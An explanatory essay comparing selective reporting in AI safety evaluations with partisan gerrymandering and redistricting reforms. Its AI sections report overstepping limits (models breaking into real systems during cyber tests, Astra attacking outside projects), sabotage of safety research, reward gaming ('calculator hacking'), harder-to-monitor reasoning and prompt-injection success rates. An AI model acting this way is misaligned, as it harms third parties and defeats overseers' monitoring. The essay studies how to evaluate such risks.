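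In the remaining prompt-injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for Sol. An automated attacker, GPT-Red, produced those attacks, and OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company, used attacks from its own public contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Part of the gap between Astra's failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% comes from the number of attempts, since a 0.21% failure rate per attempt would give an attacker about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. The rest may reflect the different attacks. Both tests show an improvement over Sol, but readers who saw only the first could think the problem was nearly solved.

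Merging "hate" and "harassment" could also have hidden a change. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the safe rate fell from 94.3% to 86.8% for hate and rose from 79.0% to 82.2% for harassment. An equal-weight average of the two would have fallen by only about 2 points. OpenAI had already traced the fall in the hate score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The two categories do overlap, and OpenAI announced the merger in a note below the results. Readers also needed that note to follow "violence" from card to card, because it had been renamed "gore", the only category in which OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 didn't perform similarly to earlier models.

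### Tests built from an older model's failures

OpenAI built its difficult test conversations around cases its existing models were handling badly. For Astra, it added a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Selecting prompts this way makes a test hard, but it also gives a new model an advantage over an old one.

Suppose two models are equally safe, and each gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 test prompts. An evaluator keeps only the 100 prompts that the older model failed. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the newer one will fail about ten of these, so it scores 90% and the older one scores zero. On the full set, both score 90%. In practice, the newer model's apparent advantage is probably smaller, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses and the older model may pass some of the prompts on a second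 run. Even so, this selection favors the newer model, somewhat as polling only people who are unhappy with an incumbent would favor the challenger.

OpenAI discloses this. It describes the older models' lower scores on the jailbreak prompts as expected and warns that they don't represent ordinary use. It also ran a fairer comparison, in which attackers adapted to each model's answers, and Astra did better than earlier models there too. The improvement therefore seems real, but the fixed prompts are a poor measure of its size.

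Absolute scores have the opposite bias, because a suite made up of known failures makes every model look less safe than it would in ordinary use. A developer that wanted a high headline score would be unlikely to choose prompts this way, but one that wanted to show progress might.

### Changes at Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its reports too. It added a largely qualitative section on users' experiences to its card for Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its tests of long conversations to keep up with new threats and changes in attackers' behavior. It concluded that Sonnet 5 was comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in overall safety. Where the tests have changed, that comparison is reliable only if Anthropic ran the new version on both models.

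Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections, including fixes to several figures that had the wrong model name. A similar list of tests added, dropped or changed since the last card would make the developer's selection of tests much easier to check.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. The analysis still found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

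The reviewers' most serious criticism is that Anthropic published unfavorable results under what they call a reassuring headline. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but the reviewers consider the headline the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence supports. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card.

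Missing results are harder to correct than reassuring headlines. A reader who distrusts a report's summary can check it against the published numbers, as the reviewers did, but cannot check the results of a test that the developer never mentioned.

### Twenty-seven versions of Llama 4

In 2025, Singh and colleagues criticized Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, for letting developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Drawing on that analysis in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report that Meta had submitted 27 private variants of Llama 4. They argue that the practice artificially raised Meta's scores and blurred the difference between its best performer and the version it released to the public.

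The leaderboard's operators agreed that Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters, and they tightened their policies. But they rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that every developer was free to submit more models.

Equal access doesn't remove the bias. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by luck alone. A developer that submitted only one model wouldn't get this advantage. New votes on the winning variant would remove most of the advantage.

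But if the variants really differ, testing many of them is a sensible way to find a good one. A party does much the same when it polls voters about several possible candidates and nominates the most popular. This isn't gerrymandering, because the electorate and the district lines stay the same. It becomes misleading if someone other than the popular candidate takes office. Meta did roughly this when it released a different version of Llama 4 from the one near the top of the leaderboard.

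Unlike choosing among model variants, choosing among tests changes the tests and not the model, so the two practices need different checks. An outsider can expose a misleading choice of variant by running the same tests on the released model, but needs tests from outside the developer's set to expose a flattering choice of tests.

OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model running with more computation, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could matter. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgment about when separate tests are needed.

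### Results with safeguards switched on

A developer can also choose the conditions of a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting the results of tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They warn about reporting results only for a model with its safeguards in place, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

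Suppose a model without a filter helps with 40 of 100 dangerous requests, and adding a filter blocks 38 of those 40 answers. The failure rate with the filter is 2%. That is the right figure for ordinary users, but an attacker who gets past the filter has a model that helps with 40% of dangerous requests. Publishing both figures shows how much the low failure rate depends on the filter.

OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. Without the policy, Astra produced harmful or unauthorized outcomes in 3.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.8%. With the policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra therefore looks more than five times as safe as Sol without the policy, but less than three times as safe with it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without its outer safeguards, but tested Astra's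 behavior toward teenagers with the protections for under-18s switched on. It states the condition in each case.

STREAM would make such choices visible. Its checklist covers whether a report names the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during testing, and the results under other conditions. It also covers whether the developer said what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it did so in advance. But the checklist doesn't cover tests that the developer ran and left out. A report could meet every criterion for the tests it includes and still omit the one with the most worrying result.

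### Good reasons to change a suite

Developers sometimes have to change their tests, because a suite left unchanged for years would contain many questions that models had seen in training and few of the latest attacks. The usual reasons for dropping a test or withholding a result are easy to give and hard to check, but each implies evidence that a reader could look for.

| Reason | What a reader should find if it is true |
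|---|---|
| Saturation | The latest models, including the new one, scored close to the maximum |
| Contamination | The model does better on the old questions than on new ones of the same kind |
| Overlap | The dropped test and the remaining one give similar results |
| Faulty grading | People who check the answers often disagree with the grades |
| Cost | The developer dropped expensive tests whatever their results |
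| Dangerous detail | The prompts are missing, but the scores usually aren't |

Contamination usually raises scores on refusal tests, and scores on a saturated test are high by definition. A developer that drops tests for these reasons should therefore lose mostly good results. If the dropped tests had bad scores, the explanation is much less convincing.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a high score is the alarming one. If a model answers nearly every question about handling viruses correctly, the test is saturated, but dropping it would remove evidence of danger. Making such a test harder can also make a model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may well be better, since a real experiment doesn't come with a list of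 possible answers. But a lower score on it wouldn't mean that a new model knew less than an old one tested on the easier version.

Cost is a stronger reason for small developers than for large ones to leave out safety tests. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues argue in *EvalCards* (2025) that a reporting standard shouldn't require tests that need too much computing power. One of their examples summarizes the published results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and lists 11 capability tests and no safety tests. Cost alone doesn't explain their absence well, because many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts. A better explanation may be that base models haven't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests.

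Many developers of open models report no safety tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, a shorter kind of report, but only 75.2% had any safety-specific information. Even that was often just a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of a test.

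Developers can be justified in keeping prompts and answers secret when they contain dangerous details, especially about biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show what it withholds to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same approach would suit secret test sets such as AILuminate's.

When a developer changes a test, the best approach is to run both versions on both the old and new models. Suppose the new model scores 88% on the old test, down from the old model's 90%, and 85% on the new test, up from 70%. A developer that published only the new test's results would report a real improvement but omit a decline. OpenAI usually runs older models on its new tests, but it leaves out the new model's scores on tests it has just dropped. If a dropped test is saturated, publishing that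 score should not hurt OpenAI.

A developer could also publish a dated list of every safety test it ran on a model, even if it withheld some of the results. Readers would then know how many tests the published ones were drawn from, which both the ensemble method and the corrections for selective reporting require. Committing to the list before testing would be better still. Reuel and colleagues looked for links to such advance plans and found none for any of the 635 benchmarks.

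### Has anyone chosen a safety suite to flatter a model?

There is no documented case of a developer choosing its safety tests to make a model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies testing several variants of a model or comparing it with rivals' outdated scores, but they write only that similar concerns might arise in safety. The Llama 4 episode involved a popularity ranking, not a safety test. Simula's reviewers come closest to documenting such a case, but they objected to how Anthropic presented results it had published.

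Developers also publish results that make their models look bad. OpenAI reported that seriously unwanted actions were more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work. The Astra card disclosed that Astra's misbehavior was harder to detect from its reasoning. The card also included a UK government test in which Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. A company that chose tests only to flatter its model would have left these results out, but a company that publishes some bad results could still be withholding worse ones.

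Past misconduct in other industries gives outsiders a reason to ask AI developers to disclose more. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show what companies have done under commercial pressure, but they are not evidence about any AI developer.

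The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no developer has ever dropped a test to hide a model's weakness, because outsiders rarely see unpublished results. In North Carolina, the legislators announced their aim, the map was public, and anyone could compare it with alternatives. A developer's reasons for dropping a test are mostly in internal discussions, which outsiders would normally see only if there were a lawsuit or a leak, or if the company released them. Readers can still ask for the score on a dropped test without accusing the developer of hiding anything.

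## Independent redistricting commissions and independent AI evaluators

Asking a developer for its score on a dropped test still lets the developer choose the tests. Redistricting reformers in some states have gone further by having people who don't run for office in the districts draw them. McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, studied the 44 states with more than one House seat after the 2020 census. A commission proposed the first map in 15 of these states, and the legislature did in the other 29. Some commissions have full control of the map, while others only advise politicians.

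### Thirteen Michigan voters

Michigan's voters moved redistricting from the legislature to an independent commission in 2018, with 61% in favor. Under the *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*, the commission has 13 members: four Democrats, four Republicans and five people who identify with neither party.

Any registered voter can apply unless, in the past six years, they or a parent, child or spouse has been a candidate for partisan office, an elected official, a party officer, a paid political consultant, a lobbyist or an employee of the legislature. The secretary of state draws 200 applicants at random, weighted to resemble the state's population. The four party leaders in the legislature can each strike up to five names, and the 13 members are then drawn at random from the remaining names.

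The strikes give politicians little control. If both leaders from one party used their combined ten strikes on the other party's 60 applicants, 50 would remain, and a random draw would still pick four of them. Commissioners also can't hold partisan state or local office for five years after their appointment, so a party can't reward a helpful commissioner with a seat in the legislature during that time.

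The commission has to follow seven criteria, in this order of priority:

1. Equal populations and compliance with federal law, including the Voting Rights Act.
2. Districts that are in one piece.
3. Respect for the state's diverse population and for communities with shared interests.
4. No disproportionate advantage for any party.
5. No favor or disfavor toward incumbents or candidates.
6. Consideration of county, city and township boundaries.
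7. Reasonably compact districts.

The ranking matters because these aims conflict, as Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in *Rucho*. For example, Michigan's voters decided in advance that avoiding a party advantage takes priority over compactness. They did not decide how much advantage is too much, which Roberts also asked, and only told the commission to use accepted measures of fairness.

The commission holds at least ten public hearings before drafting any map and at least five on the drafts. The public has 45 days to comment before the final vote. Within 30 days of adopting a map, the commission must publish its data and computer code so that an outsider can reproduce the result.

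To be adopted, a map needs a majority that includes at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two unaffiliated members. If no map gets this, each commissioner can submit one, and they all rank the submissions under a points system like the Borda count. The highest-scoring map with enough support from outside its author's group wins. If no map qualifies, the secretary of state picks a submitted map at random. A party that blocks a compromise therefore can't count on getting a better map.

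The legislature must give the commission at least a quarter of what the secretary of state's office gets from the general budget, and the commission can sue if the money is inadequate. The legislature cannot change the map. The state's supreme court can send an unlawful map back to the commission but cannot adopt one of its own.

### About half a seat per state

McCartan and colleagues measured the effects of such reforms. They scored each state's procedure from 0 (none) to 4 (complete control) by how much leeway it would give a party that held every elected office involved. Michigan's score fell from nearly 4 to 0. They then compared how maps changed between the 2010 and 2020 redistricting cycles in states that had changed their procedures and in similar states that hadn't. To account for geography, they measured each map against an ensemble of neutral maps.

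A reform as strong as Michigan's brought a map about 0.6 of a seat closer to the neutral average, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 1.2. It also raised the share of competitive seats in an average state from 25% to 43%. A shift of 0.6 of a seat matters because a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party no more than one or two seats in a state.

The estimate is uncertain partly because only eight states changed their leeway score. States that adopt reforms may also differ from the rest in ways the method misses. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to presidential vote shares, which new district lines shouldn't affect, and found almost no effect.

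The effect of a redistricting reform depends heavily on its details. Adopting Michigan's procedure in every state would give Democrats about 7.8 more House seats on average, because the existing maps lean Republican. Copying New York or Ohio, where parties can still veto maps, would probably have a smaller effect. These projections are exploratory because they extend the results of a few reforms to the whole country.

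Independent commissions can also produce biased maps. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) reports that, compared with neutral alternatives, Michigan's new congressional map favored Democrats and Iowa's favored Republicans. Legislatures drew the most biased maps, which gave Republicans about two extra seats in Texas and Democrats slightly less than two in Illinois.

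Michigan's commission also failed on its highest-ranked criterion. In December 2023, a federal court found that it had drawn 13 state legislative districts in the Detroit area mainly on the basis of race, and ordered them redrawn. Excluding politicians had reduced one kind of bias, but it did not guarantee a lawful map.

### Ohio, Virginia and California

Redistricting commissions run by politicians may be no fairer than legislatures. SCOCAblog, which covers California's supreme court, applied a fairness test from a proposed federal law and found bias in 41% of the plans drawn by legislatures and 70% of those drawn by commissions with politically appointed members. Those commissions were in only seven states, so the gap is weak evidence that they do worse than legislatures, but there is little sign that they do better.

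Ohio's commission consists of the governor, the secretary of state, the auditor and four people chosen by party leaders in the legislature. The Ohio Supreme Court repeatedly struck down the state's maps in 2022, but that year's elections still used maps it had rejected.

In Virginia, by contrast, neither party could outvote the other. According to The Conversation, the state's commission had eight Democrats and eight Republicans, and half of each group were politicians. The commissioners split along party lines and produced no maps, so the state's supreme court took over. The court's maps passed the test that SCOCAblog used.

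Some commissions only advise legislatures. According to CNN, four states had advisory commissions for their congressional maps after the 2020 census, and only Maine's legislature adopted its commission's proposal. Wang and Sippy's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, which covers all 50 states, found that commissions with the final say over maps, a balance between the parties and binding court review consistently produced less biased maps, while legislatures often undermined advisory commissions.

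Even a strong commission depends on continued public support. In 2025, California's voters chose to replace their independent commission's congressional map until after the 2030 census. In Michigan, two legislators introduced *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), which would have abolished the state's commission and returned redistricting to the legislature, but it never reached the ballot.

### Outside evaluators of AI models

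Several kinds of organization evaluate AI models independently, and like Michigan's commission, they can make serious mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and published a critical report in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice until then.

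METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the nonprofit, which evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used internally at four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having one outside group examine several rival developers probably gives each less room to shape the assessment around its own strengths.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than voluntary cooperation on single projects. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and when the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Signing is voluntary and the evaluators cannot stop a release, but the AI Act, the law behind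 the Code, allows the European Commission to require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The table compares typical arrangements for outside evaluation with Michigan's commission.

| | Michigan's commission | Outside evaluators of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the main choices? | The commission draws the map | The evaluator may choose the tests, but the developer influences their scope and timing |
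| Who pays? | The state, with a guaranteed minimum | Governments, donors or the developer |
| Who may serve? | Voters without recent political ties, chosen by lottery | Experts to whom the developer grants access |
| What do they publish? | Everything needed to reproduce the map | Conclusions and some of the evidence |
| Who can overrule them? | Courts can return a map, and voters can amend the constitution | The developer can release the model anyway |

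In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making AI evaluation more like financial auditing. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company selected. They would disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

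The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The next requires the auditor to have more access to private information and to examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

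### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an evaluator can learn from material the public doesn't see. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with some passages removed. The company argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this claim for METR using the report's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

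They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of limits on what the models could do rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

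The reviewers could judge how well the report's evidence supported its conclusion. But the report was their only source, so they couldn't search Anthropic's records for evidence it had left out. They were a little like an advisory commission that may comment on the legislature's map but can't see the maps it rejected.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the published reviews are all the reviews or only those the developer accepted. A developer that could block unfavorable reviews would have the same advantage as one that could drop unfavorable tests.

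The terms for later reviews changed in October 2026, the month METR published this one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company gave up its power to veto their findings. The company kept the right to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

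METR published its first results under wider access in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning of AI automating its research. The October review covered a different risk, so the two reviews don't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment.

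Wider access also led to more secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning the way they could check the reasoning behind a map from Michigan's commission. They have to trust METR, and the fact that it has no product to sell is some reason to do so.

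Preparing for outside review can reveal problems before the reviewers start. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the company found a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

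An evaluator can also influence a developer without having power over it. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) anticipated in its updated review how the company would revise the public version.

### Advice without a veto

The most important difference between the two institutions is legal power. A map from Michigan's commission becomes law 60 days after publication, whether or not the legislature approves. A developer can release a model despite an evaluator's objections and refuse the evaluator access next time. An evaluator that depends on this access has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR's reviews have been blunt and show no sign of this.

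In this respect, AI evaluators resemble the advisory commissions that legislatures mostly ignored. But evaluators have an advantage, because other people can act on their findings. A hospital can decline to buy a model that failed an audit, while voters can't choose to live under a commission's map that the legislature rejected. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits for the AI systems they buy, especially in health and defense. This would give an auditor's findings consequences without giving the auditor control over every release.

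Timing is also harder for AI evaluators. Michigan's commission meets after each census and has about a year to adopt its maps, while AI developers release models whenever they are ready and keep changing them afterwards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before public release. That is too late to prevent harm from a model the company has already been using internally. Evaluators who work inside the company can start earlier. To deal with later changes, Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the model has changed too much for those conclusions to hold.

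Michigan's rules on who may serve would be difficult to copy for AI evaluators. The state can exclude everyone with recent political ties because millions of voters remain, and more than 6,200 people applied for the first commission. A six-year ban on anyone who had worked for an AI developer would rule out many of the people who know how to test these models. Anthropic's milder criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. These seem reasonable, but the company under evaluation shouldn't set them, just as Michigan's legislature shouldn't decide which voters are independent.

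The need for expertise also weakens the case for choosing evaluators by lottery. Michigan's commissioners can hire specialists to draw maps and explain the law, then choose between options that most people can understand. An AI evaluator may have to work out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognized that it is being tested. Thirteen randomly chosen people would have to rely on experts for nearly all of this work, so whoever picked the experts would have much of the power.

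A lottery among qualified evaluators is more promising. Suppose ten accredited organizations could audit a model, and one is much more lenient than the others. A developer that picks its own auditor can choose the lenient one every time. Under random assignment, it would get the lenient one 10% of the time, or 14% if it could first reject three of the others. A lottery would need a larger pool of evaluators than exists now, with several in each specialty, because an expert on biological weapons can't simply replace one on hacking.

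Randomly chosen citizens could still decide which harms a test suite has to cover and how much each should count, much as Michigan's voters ranked the criteria for district maps. They don't need to know how a language model works to judge how much worse a recipe for nerve gas is than a missing medical disclaimer. Experts would then write the tests and estimate how likely each harm is.

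## Dividing the choice between rivals: redistricting protocols and inspector-drawn tests

Commissions and outside auditors help only if people can agree on someone neutral. Some redistricting proposals avoid this problem by letting each party pursue its own interests but giving each a way to limit the other. The idea comes from sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses, so the cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal.

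### I cut, you freeze

Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes*, proposed a game in which the parties take turns:

1. The first party draws a complete map.
2. The second party chooses one district on that map and freezes it, so nobody can change it again.
3. The second party redraws the rest of the state and hands the map back.
4. The first party freezes one of the new districts and redraws what remains. The turns continue until the map is complete.

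Suppose a state has 9 Blue voters, 6 Red voters and three districts of five. Red could win two seats if it drew the map alone, and Blue could win all three if Blue drew it. Under the protocol, Blue wins two and Red wins one, whichever party starts.

If Blue starts with three districts it would win by 3 to 2, Red freezes one and divides the remaining 6 Blue and 4 Red voters into one district it wins by 3 to 2 and one it loses by 4 to 1. If Red starts with two districts it would win by 3 to 2 and one with only Blue voters, Blue freezes the all-Blue district, then packs five of the six Red voters into one district and wins the other.

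Pegden and colleagues prove that a party can win most of the seats only if it has at least half the voters. In a state with very many districts, a party with a minority share *V* of the vote wins a share 2*V*<sup>2</sup> of the seats, so 40% of the vote wins 32% of the seats. The protocol also limits packing, because either party can ensure that no district contains more than 2/√*n* of any group the size of one district, where *n* is the number of districts. For Texas, with 38 districts, that is about a third.

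The order of play matters more in small states. *Utility Ghost* (2018), which proposes a rival game where parties take turns assigning single precincts, objects that the first player has a substantial advantage with realistic numbers of districts. With two districts, the first player controls the whole map, because freezing one district fixes the other. With ten, Pegden and colleagues' formula gives a party with 40% of the vote four seats if it starts and three if it doesn't. This one-seat advantage is modest, since the party could win seven or eight seats by drawing the map alone and none if its opponent drew it.

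These results assume that parties can put any mix of voters in a district and that 50.1% of the vote makes a seat safe. In practice, geography limits which voters can share a district, and a party would want a larger margin.

### Define and combine

*A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca, 2023) proposes a simpler game with two moves. One party, the definer, divides the state into twice as many contiguous, equal-population districts as it needs. The other party, the combiner, joins neighboring pairs of these half-districts to make the final map.

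This makes packing risky. Suppose a Republican definer draws a half-district that is 80% Democratic. As Palmer explains in BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians' Gerrymandering?*, a Democratic combiner can pair it with a half-district that leans Republican less strongly than the first leans Democratic. If the second is 30% Democratic, the final district is 55% Democratic.

Palmer and colleagues analyzed a simplified Iowa with 30 precincts, five districts and equal support for the two parties. Either party could win four of the five seats if it drew the map alone. Under define–combine, the definer wins three seats and the combiner two, whichever party goes first.

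They then simulated the procedure in every state with at least two House districts, using votes from the 2020 presidential election. Democrats won 334 of the 429 seats when they drew every map alone and 137 when Republicans did, a swing of 197 seats. Under define–combine, changing which party went first in each state moved only 46 seats. In Georgia, the researchers first fixed four majority-Black districts and applied the procedure to the other ten. Changing which party went first made no difference in seven of ten simulations and moved one seat in the other three.

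The theory is much less favorable than the simulations. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca's *Supplementary Material for A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* solves the game for a state with no geographic limits. A definer with less than a third of the vote wins a proportional share of the seats. With a vote share *V* between a third and a half, it wins 4*V* − 1 of the seats, and with half or more, it wins every seat. The table compares the rules for a party with 40% of the vote in a large state with no geographic limits.

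| Rule | Party's share of seats if it moves first | Party's share of seats if its opponent moves first |
|---|---|---|
| One party draws the map alone | 80% | 0% |
| Define–combine | 60% | 0% |
| I cut, you freeze | 32% | 32% |

Much of define–combine's success in the simulations therefore comes from geography. A definer with 60% of the vote wins every seat only if it has a majority in every half-district, which is difficult when the other party's supporters live close together. I-cut-you-freeze has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but its many rounds make it hard to simulate on real maps. Palmer and colleagues note that no state has adopted it.

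### Who would play the other party?

Both games need two players with opposite aims. A safety report has only one obvious player, the developer, which wants a high score. The people an unsafe model could harm have the opposite aim, but they are scattered and mostly don't know that anyone is choosing tests. Someone would have to take their place as the second player, such as a government institute, a rival company or a team of testers paid for each failure they find.

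Define–combine could work for drawing hazard categories. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 prompts drew unsafe answers, and a category of ten failed if it contained at least two. A developer drawing the categories alone can get eight of the ten to pass. If the developer instead sorts the prompts into 20 groups of five and a critic pairs the groups, the developer's best plan is to pack the unsafe answers into four groups. The critic then pairs each of these with a clean group, so four categories fail and six pass. But if the critic sorts first and puts one unsafe answer in each group, all ten categories fail however the developer pairs the groups. It would matter a great deal who sorts first, and many of the resulting categories would make little sense to a reader.

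Taking turns works even less well for choosing which tests to include. Suppose a model passes 24 of 40 tests, and the developer and a critic each choose four for a suite of eight. The developer picks four tests the model passes and the critic picks four it fails, so the model scores 50%. A much safer model that passed 36 of the 40 would get the same score. Redistricting doesn't have this problem because every voter must go into some district, so a party's overall support still affects the result. A hostile critic is good at finding a model's weaknesses, but the tests they pick are a poor measure of how common those weaknesses are.

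### An inspector with a random sample

The second player can check a published average by choosing tests at random, so it doesn't need to be hostile. Komiyama and Maehara, who showed how easily a reporter can mislead by selecting datasets, call this player the inspector. The reporter publishes results on datasets of its choice, and the inspector runs the same comparison on others drawn at random from the same population. If the published results are much better than the inspector's, the reporter's selection was probably biased.

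The test uses the statistic

*Z* = (*m<sub>P</sub>* − *m<sub>I</sub>*) / √(1/*N<sub>P</sub>* + 1/*N<sub>I</sub>*),

where *m<sub>P</sub>* is the average of the reporter's *N<sub>P</sub>* published results and *m<sub>I</sub>* is the average of the inspector's *N<sub>I</sub>* results. Both averages are in units of the standard deviation between datasets. At the 5% level, the inspector reports bias if *Z* is above about 1.645.

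Suppose a developer publishes a model's scores on ten safety tests, which average 95%, and an inspector draws ten other tests, on which the model averages 86%. If scores typically vary by 10 points between tests, the gap is 0.9 standard deviations and *Z* is 0.9/√0.2, or about 2.0. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. With five tests on each side, the same gap would give a *Z* of 1.4, which is too small to count as evidence of bias.

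Komiyama and Maehara tried this on the false claim described earlier, in which five hand-picked datasets out of 66 made logistic regression look better than boosted trees. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. That selection was extreme, however, and milder ones would be harder to detect with so few datasets. Komiyama and Maehara therefore also require the reporter to show an improvement of some minimum size, which can be smaller when both sides use more datasets.

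Unlike the stricter test described earlier, this method doesn't require knowing how many results the reporter left unpublished, so it suits safety reports well. But the inspector needs access to the model and a pool of tests to draw from. If the pool is skewed, a random sample from it will be too, as with the random suites used earlier as a baseline.

Real conversations are one possible population to draw tests from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took random points in ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after the user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. OpenAI used the share of bad answers to forecast the model's behavior after release. For problems whose frequency later changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the types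 of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Some forecasts were badly wrong. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training, in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. An inspector would also still need separate tests for rare disasters, since a random sample of 100,000 conversations might contain no serious request for help with a biological weapon.

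Outside inspectors can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that the developer didn't assemble for the test. The method's forecasts were weaker with WildChat but still useful.

### Secret tests and public trust

Random selection may also change how developers train their models. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyze testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each knows about some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer tries to maximize its expected score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on other tasks.

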